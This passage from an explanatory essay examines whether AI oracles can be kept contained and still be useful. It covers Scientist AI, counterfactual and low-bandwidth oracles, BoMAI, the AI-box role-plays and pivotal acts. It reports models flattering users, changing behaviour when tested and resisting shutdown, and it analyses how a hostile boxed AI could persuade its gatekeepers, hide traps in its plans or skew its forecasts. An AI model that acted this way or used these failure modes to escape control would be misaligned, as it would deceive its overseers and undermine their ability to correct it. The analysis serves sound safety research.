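| Task | Friendly AI that acts | Oracle that proposes plans | Oracle that proves theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify what people value | In full | In part, to rank plans and report the side effects that matter | Unnecessary |
| Keep goals stable while the AI rewrites itself | Necessary | Unnecessary if the builders forbid rewriting | Unnecessary if the builders forbid rewriting |
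| Model the world, including people | Necessary | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Explain answers honestly | Useful | Essential | A simple program can check the proof |

A reader of *Tools versus agents* proposed something like the last column. The AI receives a set of axioms and a statement to prove or disprove, scores higher the faster it answers, and returns to its original state afterwards. It has a goal but knows nothing about the outside world. Another reader replied that pure mathematics would not change the world by itself. The system would become much more useful once people gave it physics, and potentially dangerous once they gave it detailed knowledge of humans.

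The objection is weak against the theorem prover and strong against an oracle that plans how to stop other projects. Even with such an oracle, the operators would have much less work to do if they could build it without self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought in 2012 that this was possible but unlikely. It looks more realistic now that developers have produced general-purpose language models by training them on text, without any model rewriting its own program. This advantage may not last, because the leading companies are trying to get their current models to design the next ones.

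### What today's language models do

Developers can easily restrict a language model to printing text, so in that sense Karnofsky's tool exists. But he assumed that programmers could find and read the code that scores the program's options. A language model's output depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no line of code shows whether the model selects answers because they are true or because they are persuasive.

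Researchers therefore have to judge from behaviour. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) offers three measures of agency: how rigidly a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, how far it can work without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI without goals, instead divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (what a system is able to do). Putting a system in a box takes away affordances but doesn't change its intelligence or goal-directedness.

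Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers that evaluators prefer more likely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both stages of training can produce goals that nobody intended. A model that imitates people may also imitate their drives, including the wish to survive. Rewarding a model for pleasing evaluators teaches it to choose words by their effect on the reader, as in the right-hand formula above.

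They cite evidence that models flatter users and endorse their mistaken beliefs, a habit researchers call sycophancy. They also cite 2025 work by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which models noticed when somebody was testing them and changed their behaviour. In 2026 Schlatter and colleagues reported that models resisted a shutdown while a task was unfinished, much like Yudkowsky's block-stacker.

A related experiment on LawZero's research page tests whether models can detect interference with their own processing. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence of a text, they switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch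 off signals in the same way during training, so a model might be able to distinguish training from real use. A model with a hidden goal would need such an ability if it were to behave well only while its developers could still correct it, though the experiment isn't evidence that these models have goals.

Together these results are evidence against the idea that a language model will be a pure tool by default, but they don't show that current models have lasting preferences about who controls the world. A model may resist shutdown only until it finishes its task, or because it was trained on many stories in which people and machines do the same. Operators would need to worry about such resistance too, but a model would need a more durable goal to sabotage their plans over months. Sycophancy is the more immediate problem for an oracle, since operators under pressure will strongly hope for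 a particular answer.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks developers could avoid these goals by training AI differently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They suggested it could speed up research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people design smarter AI safely. Bengio founded LawZero to develop the idea. He confirmed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that a user would give the system a statement and get back the probability that the statement is true in a given context.

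Ordinary language models learn from text as people wrote it, whereas Scientist AI would learn from a version that separates "somebody claimed X" from "X is true". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as observed facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as a claim, and the system would have to work out whether it was true.

Suppose the system starts by giving a 5% chance to the idea that a certain herb cures malaria, and then reads an article whose author recommends it. If such authors would recommend it 90% of the time when it works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the probability becomes

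$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 7\%$$

A system that had learned to imitate the author would just recommend the herb. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, and Scientist AI would try to approximate the result of applying it to all its data. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the predictor would give each one a probability.

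The other main requirement is "consequence invariance", meaning that training never rewards the system for what happens after people use its answers. The developers fix the data in advance and adjust the predictor only so that it explains the data better. They can add later events to the data for a future version, but they must not choose one version over another because its advice turned out well.

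This rule would be hard for the operators of a demon in a box to follow. *An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends rewarding the AI only after its share-price predictions have made money, which is the kind of feedback Bengio and colleagues forbid. Operators in a race would also be tempted to replace any version whose advice had failed. If they did this often enough, they would select for systems whose answers have the effects the operators want.

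In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with a safety check on its answers:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

They group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If $C$ is a billion, the limit is 100%, so the result provides no guarantee of safety.

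They expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor has to underestimate the danger 20 times, and a random predictor has a one-in-ten chance of doing so each time. If the errors are independent, only one random predictor in $10^{20}$ would make them all. But the share could be closer to one in ten if the errors have a common cause, such as a single misunderstanding about computer security. They expect $C$ to be small because training doesn't reward the predictor for causing anything, including harm. These arguments are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't give values for $R$ and $C$. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the case as resting on assumptions, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them.

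The predictor might also know things it doesn't report, a problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Explainer should help, because it must state its reasons in words that people can inspect. Bengio (2025) accepted in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might withhold knowledge, but argued that it would not lie. The 2026 paper concedes that beliefs the system never puts into words could remain hidden.

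### Checking other AIs

The most immediate use of Scientist AI would be as a guardrail on another AI. When the other AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of a specified harm with and without that action. If the action raises the chance by too much, the guardrail blocks it. This is close to the test that Amodei suggested in 2013, except that the forecast comes from a separate system, which its designers hope will have no stake in the plan.

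The 2026 paper applies the same check to the predictor's own answers and measures the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance of harm if the system answers and $p_0$ is the chance if it stays silent. If answering raises the risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives about 0.69, so the guardrail would withhold that answer too. Because doubling even a tiny risk can block an answer, somebody has to choose the threshold carefully to keep the system useful.

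LawZero has mainly produced papers so far. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Such a guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners choose to install it.

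Critics doubt both the method and the timing. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that a successful Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as an agent, and questions whether a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* discusses related work by Bengio on limits to harm. It questions whether anyone can enforce the guarantee's conditions without first assuming the safety it is meant to prove. The same question applies to $C$ and $R$. A developer who could show that training does not favour dangerous predictors would already have solved much of the problem.

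The demon-in-a-box strategy has a further difficulty, because the operators need plans and the predictor supplies only probabilities. Someone has to write a program that generates possible plans, uses the predictor to evaluate each one and picks the best. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one in every 100,000 dangerous plans as safe. A program that tries ten million dangerous plans will find about 100 that pass, and if dangerous plans tend to be effective, some of those 100 will rank near the top. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden goal, because the surrounding program does the search that Yudkowsky warned about. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover accidental errors by the predictor or agents built on it.

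Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports that Bengio has extended the Scientist AI design and now believes the same predictor could power a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics worry other AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Operators who chose it for its safety would have to finish building it, then find and carry out a plan, before a rival using ordinary training methods overtook them.

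## Keeping the system contained while using its answers

Operators who can't tell whether their system has goals of its own have to plan for the possibility that it does and that those goals conflict with human survival. Building the system would be pointless if they ignored its answers, so researchers have looked for ways to use answers from a system that nobody trusts. Most of their proposals either limit what the system can do or arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing people.

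### Four families of safeguards

The methods that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) fall roughly into four families.

Physical isolation means keeping the machine in a secure building, off every network, with a reliable way to cut its power. This makes it harder for the AI to act directly, but it doesn't stop the AI from influencing the outside world through its answers, which the operators deliberately take out of the building.

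Operators can also avoid asking about certain subjects, cap the length of replies, or withhold facts about the world and about themselves. Each limit makes the oracle less useful. An oracle given no information about politics can't predict how a government would respond to a plan, and a one-word answer can't describe a plan.

Resets erase what the machine learned from the last conversation but do not change its goals. They help most when its reward also depends only on the current question, because then it has no later reward to prepare for.

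The remaining methods try to shape the system's goals. One idea, which Armstrong developed, is to make a machine indifferent to some event. Take the block-stacking AI, which expected 1,000 blocks if it covered its off button and fewer if it didn't. Suppose the builders credit it with 1,000 blocks whenever somebody presses the button. It now expects 1,000 either way, so it gains nothing by covering the button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it might knock the button off the wall while reaching for a block.

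### Yudkowsky's role-plays

Any safeguard that lets an AI's answers out still leaves a person reading them. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether such a person could be talked into releasing the AI. He played a contained AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. A gatekeeper who kept the AI contained would win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki entry about the games, Yudkowsky won the first of three later games and lost the other two.

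Three releases in five games are compatible with a true release rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Even that range assumes a random sample, which these games were not. Yudkowsky played the AI each time, and his policy was to play only people who supported boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Still, one release refutes the claim that a resolute gatekeeper can't be persuaded. If a person can do it, a much more capable machine presumably can too. The games can't show how often a trained team with real lives at stake would give in. They also don't help train such a team, because the rules forbid both players from revealing what happened. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected people who heard the winning argument to tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them.

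The rules also leave out the danger that matters most to the demon-in-a-box strategy, which is that the gatekeeper might accept a blueprint that a real AI could exploit. He lost only if he voluntarily released the AI. He also decided alone, without a committee or advice from friends. A second reader might well stop a colleague from being talked into releasing the AI, but would be less help with a plan whose flaw neither of them can see.

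Another precaution is to watch the machine, but this may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. The oracle can have any level of intelligence, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it and so earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position gives such an answer whatever the question.

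The operators could switch the oracle off, without rewarding it, before anyone reads its answer. The oracle would then have no reason to influence its readers, but it would also have no reason to get the answer right.

The counterfactual oracle is meant to fix this. After it answers, a random event determines what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and pays the oracle according to its accuracy:

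$$\text{reward} = \mathbf{1}(\text{hidden}) \times S(\text{answer}, \text{truth})$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\text{hidden})$ equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score when the forecaster reports its true expectation. A common choice is minus the squared error. Suppose a share is equally likely to end the month at $10 or $20. A forecast of $15 has a squared error of 25 in both cases. A forecast of $10 has a squared error of either 0 or 100, which averages 50, so $15 is the better answer.

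Under this formula, the oracle can't increase its reward by influencing people. Its reward is zero whenever people read its answer, so it can only be rewarded for answers nobody has read, and those can't have changed the outcome. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors could read it, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero.

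The network's published forecasts stayed wrong. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once investors had read a forecast of 6. If the network's rewards had depended on its published forecasts, it could have earned more by forecasting 10.5, since the company's profit would then have been 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, which is 10.5. That forecast would have been perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle avoids this kind of influence, but the forecasts people read contain some error as a result.

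The design works only if hidden answers stay hidden, the oracle cannot affect the random event, the automatic scorer resists manipulation, and the oracle's only goal is its reward for the current question.

The reward for answers that people read must be exactly zero. Suppose the operators hide 1% of answers and read the other 99%. If a mistake lets the oracle expect about 1% of the normal reward for each read answer, those rewards together will influence it about as much as all the rewards for hidden answers.

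A machine must also be able to score the answer without help. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must still test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. If an answer stays hidden, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would foresee this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so the two could influence events through each other.

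In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such machines. The announcement, *Contest*, shows how operators could get help choosing, for example, which research team to fund. They promise that if the answer stays hidden, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask which team would most consistently beat the team it was paired with.

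Armstrong thought the best entries for this oracle used it to speed up difficult human work. The operators could ask what a team of experts would write after a year on some problem, and have the experts do the work only if the answer stays hidden. If they hide one answer in a hundred, then for every hundred questions they can expect to read 99 predicted reports and have the experts do one year of work. That would greatly help a group with a short lead. But the oracle predicts whatever report would appear at the end of the year. If an unfriendly AI might take over before then, the oracle may predict a report written by that AI.

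### Forecasting a rival's success

Suppose the operators ask a counterfactual oracle whether a rival project will build an unfriendly AI within two years. The outcome counts as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance is 70%, the oracle should answer 70%, because that forecast has an average squared error of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both average 0.25.

The forecast is valuable as a warning. The operators can try to make it false, and the oracle loses nothing if they succeed. But they can't tell from the 70% figure why the rival is likely to succeed or what they could do about it.

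The number may also be wrong, because an unfriendly AI could easily destroy the scorer before the forecast is scored. Suppose the chance of disaster is 70%, the scorer would survive only one disaster in ten, and the oracle gets a fixed reward of zero whenever the scorer is gone. The oracle's forecast then affects its reward only when the scorer survives. Those cases are the 7% in which the scorer survives a disaster and the 30% in which there is no disaster. The forecast that maximizes the oracle's reward is therefore 7 divided by 37, or about 19%, which would falsely reassure the operators.

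The operators could avoid this by asking about an earlier sign of danger, such as whether the rival will finish training a model above a certain size by June. A machine could check that while it was still safe to do so. The operators would then have to judge for themselves how much the sign mattered.

To get advice on prevention, they could use the method from the contest. They would write down ten plans, promise to carry out one at random if the oracle's answer stays hidden, and ask how likely each plan is to succeed. This avoids the difficulty only if they would keep the promise, even for a plan that the oracle forecasts will almost certainly fail. If they would back out of a plan at the last moment, the oracle will forecast the result of backing out. They can therefore ask only about plans they are prepared to try without advice.

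Training is also slow. A question about the next two years takes two years to score, and at a 1% hiding rate the operators need about 100 questions to get one score. They would have to train the oracle on questions with quick answers and hope that it did equally well on the slow ones.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick an answer from a short list. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade anyone to release the AI. With a longer list, the operators have to check that none of the answers is dangerous. They could also estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones.

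People always read this oracle's answer, and they decide its reward after seeing what happens. Suppose they ask which of $n$ companies will have the best-performing shares next week. If the chosen company comes in at rank $k$, the reward is

$$\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for picking the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

Because people score the oracle's answers, they can ask about things no machine could measure. For example, they might fund one research project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if they like its project better. They don't have to define "better" in advance, as long as the oracle can predict what they will think.

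The weakness is that the oracle may earn its reward by changing the outcome. Suppose the operators ask which of five rival projects will finish first. If a government reads the answer and closes the named project, the answer will be wrong. If the government instead buys the project and gives it more computers, the answer may come true for that reason alone. An oracle that predicts these effects has a reason to name whichever project would benefit most from being named. The safest questions are therefore those where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

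The list also has to stay short, and splitting a question into parts can remove the protection that a short list gives. Suppose the operators think any five-bit message, which is one of 32 options, is safe. Their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They have checked 32 options for each oracle, but nobody has checked the 1,024 messages the two can produce together. If the operators can score only the complete answer, both oracles gain from a dangerous combination. Splitting the question is safe only if the operators can check and reward each half before asking for the next.

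A chip designer can often work like this, testing one part at a time. A plan to stop every other AI project is harder to divide, because the operators may not find out whether half of it works until they have carried out all of it. They could instead write 32 complete plans and ask the oracle to choose one. It might choose much better than they would, but it couldn't suggest a plan they hadn't thought of.

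### The boxed myopic agent

Both of those designs need the oracle to care only about its current reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to prove that a learning system could come to behave this way even if it understood the outside world. They called their design BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

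BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the session, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current session and ignores later sessions. Its rewards for the session are settled by the time the door opens, so nothing it causes the operator to do outside can change them.

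BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole session. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor helps less over time and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They speculate that BoMAI would do far better, because no human learns everything their observations could teach them.

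The sealed room isn't enough to guarantee containment, because BoMAI acts on what it believes about its rewards. It could believe that they depend only on what the operator does in the room, or that later events outside the room can change them. If nothing outside has ever affected a reward, both beliefs fit everything BoMAI has seen.

The design therefore favours theories that need little memory while the door is shut. A theory that needs $\ell$ units of memory during a session starts with a weight proportional to

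$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, ten extra units of memory make a theory about 1,000 times less likely at the start. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they make it ten billion times less likely. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that keeps track of it. The proof calls a theory benign if it doesn't connect the session's rewards to outside events that BoMAI caused during that session. The main safety theorem says that

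$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{BoMAI's leading theory is benign from some session onwards}) = 1$$

Builders can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the penalty harsh enough. This result was a real advance on a verbal argument that a box should work, and its assumptions are unusually explicit.

The proof's assumptions are also demanding. The truth about the world has to be among the theories that BoMAI considers, so in practice it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. No computer could do this, as Cohen and colleagues admit. No information may leave the room while the door is shut, and nobody may tamper with the computer. The proof also assumes that any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true theory.

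In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter looked for evidence on the last point by comparing AI programs that performed well in ten simulated environments. They used the width of each program's neural network as a rough measure of its memory. The networks were generally wider for larger environments. One environment with 2 variables needed a width of 20, and one with 24 variables needed 400. But another with 24 variables needed 1,600, and one with 3 needed only 8. The researchers called this evidence preliminary. A more direct test would be to add something to one environment and check whether an accurate model of the larger version always needs more memory.

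The theorem doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this should happen early, because BoMAI can quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof, and operators racing a rival can't wait indefinitely for BoMAI to become harmless.

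A harsher penalty may also make BoMAI slower to learn. If the true theory needs 20 units of memory, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts its starting weight, relative to a theory that needs no memory, from about one in a million to one in $10^{20}$. As the true theory's starting weight falls, the bound on how long BoMAI relies on its mentor gets weaker. A harsher penalty therefore gives the operators more confidence that BoMAI will become harmless, but a weaker guarantee of how soon it will become useful.

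### Convincing answers and correct ones

Even a harmless BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. The operator has to score a plan before leaving the room, so the score can't depend on whether the plan works. BoMAI therefore can't safely use the delayed, profit-based reward that *An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that when a plan turns out to be faulty, the operators return to the room with a better understanding of the problem and ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against its next proposal. The researchers consider deception at this stage tolerable because people can keep tinkering until the answers improve. That may be fair for designing a better battery, but when the task is to stop every unfriendly AI, one bad plan may use up the lead or start a war, and the operators may not get another try.

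They also consider a case where BoMAI threatens an operator, and reply that he can avoid any harm by doing nothing once he leaves the room. This is a good reply for a laboratory, but the demon-in-a-box strategy fails unless the operators act on the AI's answers.

The 2021 paper proposes two versions of BoMAI that should give more truthful answers. In one, two AIs in the same sealed room debate a question, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", and the operator decides which wins. Each AI gains by exposing the other's errors, and both lose if the door opens early.

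The other version earns no reward from the operator. It talks to him about some future event, and he then states how likely he thinks the event is. If he gives it a probability $c$, the AI aims to maximise

$$\ln c \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \ln(1-c) \ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

Suppose the operator initially gives an event a 50% chance, and the conversation raises his estimate to 80%. The score improves from about −0.69 to −0.22 if the event happens, but falls to about −1.61 if it doesn't. The AI does best by making him a better forecaster. This works for questions about what will happen, but the strategy also needs someone to work out what to do.

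### How risk grows with use

The danger of acting on answers builds up in the same way as the danger of an AI rewriting itself. If each answer independently has a chance $r$ of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in $n$ questions is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

| Risk per question | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
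| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

An operator might reasonably accept a 1% risk of disaster for one important answer, but if every question carries that risk, disaster is more likely than not after 100 questions.

The formula holds only if the risks are independent, and for a single AI they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is hostile, in which case each answer carries a 10% risk, and otherwise it is safe. The first answer carries a 1% risk, as before. But the risk over 100 questions is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the system is safe.

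In that example, 50 harmless answers would also lower the chance that the system is hostile from 10% to less than 0.1%. This is reassuring only if a hostile system would act at random. A hostile system that waited for an important question would also give 50 harmless answers, so the operators would have learned nothing about whether the system is hostile.

Answers that are safe separately may also be dangerous together, as with the two low-bandwidth oracles. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 100 answers make 4,950. If each pair independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of being disastrous, the risk is less than 0.5% after ten answers but about 39% after 100. Limiting the length of each answer doesn't remove this risk and may increase it, since the operators need more answers to learn the same amount.

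Refusing to ask anything is also dangerous if a rival is about to finish building an unfriendly AI. Suppose the operators have a 10% chance of stopping unfriendly AI without help, and each answer removes 2% of the remaining chance of failure. If each answer also carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, their chance of success peaks at about 41% after about 49 questions and falls to 32% after 100. If the risk is 0.1% per answer, it peaks at about 82% after about 146 questions. Real operators wouldn't know how much each answer helped or how dangerous it was, and a rival close behind them would give them a reason to keep asking.

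## Turning answers into prevention

Even if the containment holds and everything the oracle prints is true, the operators still need a question whose answer would let them stop every rival project, and they have to be able to act on that answer.

### The provability oracle

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, two characters, Alice and Bob, keep tightening the box around an AI to stop anything dangerous from leaving. Alice starts with a computer sealed in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth. When Bob worries that the AI will manipulate people, she cuts each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives. She would ask the AI which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger. Bob replies that a hostile AI could name whichever policy makes a future hostile AI more likely.

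Alice's last design avoids this problem. People write a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI looks for a proof of it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, and no person ever sees the proof.

A 1 is reliable whatever the AI wants, because a false proof fails the check. The operators learn less from a 0, since the AI may have found a proof and withheld it. If they submit 20 provable statements, a hostile AI has $2^{20}$, or about a million, choices of which ones to prove, so it still has a little influence. It is hard to see how it could use that influence, and Bob agrees that the system might be safe.

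Bob objects that the machine is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could advance mathematics further than people would in 200 years. He answers that researchers at MIRI hardly ever know which theorem they need, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so Alice's machine would put their field perhaps a month ahead. The AI would be more useful if it proposed its own theorems about how to design a safe AI, but then it could also hide a trap in the design.

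AI can now write proofs of the kind Alice wanted. By November 2026, AI systems were producing proofs of famous conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's axioms differ slightly from ZF, but it does the job of Alice's checker. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to read a ten-million-line proof, but nobody would have to, because Lean would check it. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that Lean lets researchers trust AI-written proofs.

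A computer can therefore check an answer that no person has time to read. This strengthens the case for oracles when the operators can state exactly what they want. But Bob's objection still stands, because proving a famous conjecture, however important, doesn't stop any company from building a dangerous AI.

The most useful theorems for the operators may be about software. They could ask for a proof that no incoming message can make a certain program leak its data, which would make the oracle harder to steal but would protect only one system. Nobody knows how to state in ZF that no rival will build an unfriendly AI, since that is a claim about companies, governments and machines. It also isn't true yet, and the operators want help making it true. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* accordingly lists dramatic progress in theorem proving as not enough, at least if the AI doesn't explain its results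 to people.

### Weak acts and uncheckable plans

Yudkowsky made the general argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He pointed out that a sponge is very safe, but that building one would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train most AI. Swarms of tiny machines would find and destroy them. He did not recommend this. He chose the example because it would take slightly more power than a real pivotal act, and because he thought all the real candidates were too far outside acceptable politics to discuss openly.

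The strategy would have an easy way forward if an AI too weak to be dangerous could do something that stopped every other AI project and that people couldn't do without AI. Yudkowsky claimed that no such act exists. People have looked for one without success, and he saw no reason why there should be one. Stopping every other project takes a lot of power, and a system that can provide it can't be safe merely because it is weak.

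Yudkowsky argued that a contained oracle doesn't escape the dilemma, even if it only writes plans and people read them first. A plan can achieve what people couldn't achieve alone only if the AI knows something they don't, he said, so they will be unable to work out everything the plan would do. He compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they have never learned. The operators couldn't learn by practising either, because other people would notice if they made a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs.

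Paul Christiano disputed this in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. The difference is extreme for machine-checked proofs and milder in engineering. If an oracle designs a lock that disables a stolen chip, the operators can pay a hundred engineers to try to break the lock before relying on it.

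They can't test in the same way how fifty governments would react to learning that every new chip has a lock. A plan to stop all rival projects depends largely on such reactions, and it has to work while some of the people involved try to defeat it. Christiano is right about many parts of the plan, but Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for the plan as a whole.

Yudkowsky's claim may not rule out prevention by persuasion. People may be unwilling to do something they could already do today. If an oracle changed their minds, it would not need to invent anything beyond their understanding.

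### Small contributions instead of one act

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about much of the danger. He thought AI might disempower humanity abruptly, and that countries often fail at policy problems like getting everyone not to build powerful AI. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because no single contribution would have to end the danger. He argued that AI systems that do what people want could speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he called "free energy", the unclaimed opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

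Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster every year for 20 years. Humanity then has about a 12% chance of getting through. If five separate improvements each cut the yearly risk by a fifth, it falls to

$$10\% \times 0.8^5 \approx 3.3\%$$

and the chance of getting through rises to about 51%. If safety research also shortens the dangerous period to ten years, the chance is about 72%. None of the five improvements would count as a pivotal act.

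The calculation assumes that the improvements reach the projects that cause the risk. If nearly all of the danger comes from one reckless laboratory that ignores the improvements, humanity's chance stays close to 12%. Yudkowsky expected this, because progress in hardware and software lets weaker and weaker groups build dangerous AI. He guessed that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others could do it too.

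A reader in the LessWrong discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* complained instead that the term encourages people to look for heroic actions, and thought that people mostly don't make complex systems safer that way. This is good advice for choosing research projects, but it is less helpful to operators who know of a particular reckless laboratory and want to know what to do about it.

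Christiano's picture also only partly fits a contained oracle. An oracle can provide research results and evidence as text from inside its box, but using up free energy requires AI systems working throughout the economy, and a contained oracle can't do that itself.

### Four ways to stop other projects

The means that people have proposed differ less in what they demand of the oracle than in what they demand of everyone else.

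| Means | What the oracle supplies | What people must do | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor computing worldwide | Designs for chips that report their location, and ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets | Register chips, visit sites and punish evasion | Laws on chip sales at home; consent or coercion abroad |
| Disable rivals' systems | Judgements about which projects are dangerous, and means of setting them back | Decide on each attack, carry it out, and repeat it when the rival recovers | A state's powers of war and covert action, which no company has |
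| Persuade governments | Evidence of the danger that outsiders can reproduce | Present it, answer critics, and pass and enforce laws | Freedom to speak, then the governments' own power to legislate |
| Gain an overwhelming technical advantage | Designs for weapons, defences or new industries | Build them, then impose limits on everyone else | Command of armed forces at home; no lawful authority covers the whole world |

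**Monitoring computing.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, sets out the most detailed scheme. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would visit data centres, and cameras would show whether the chips were still there.

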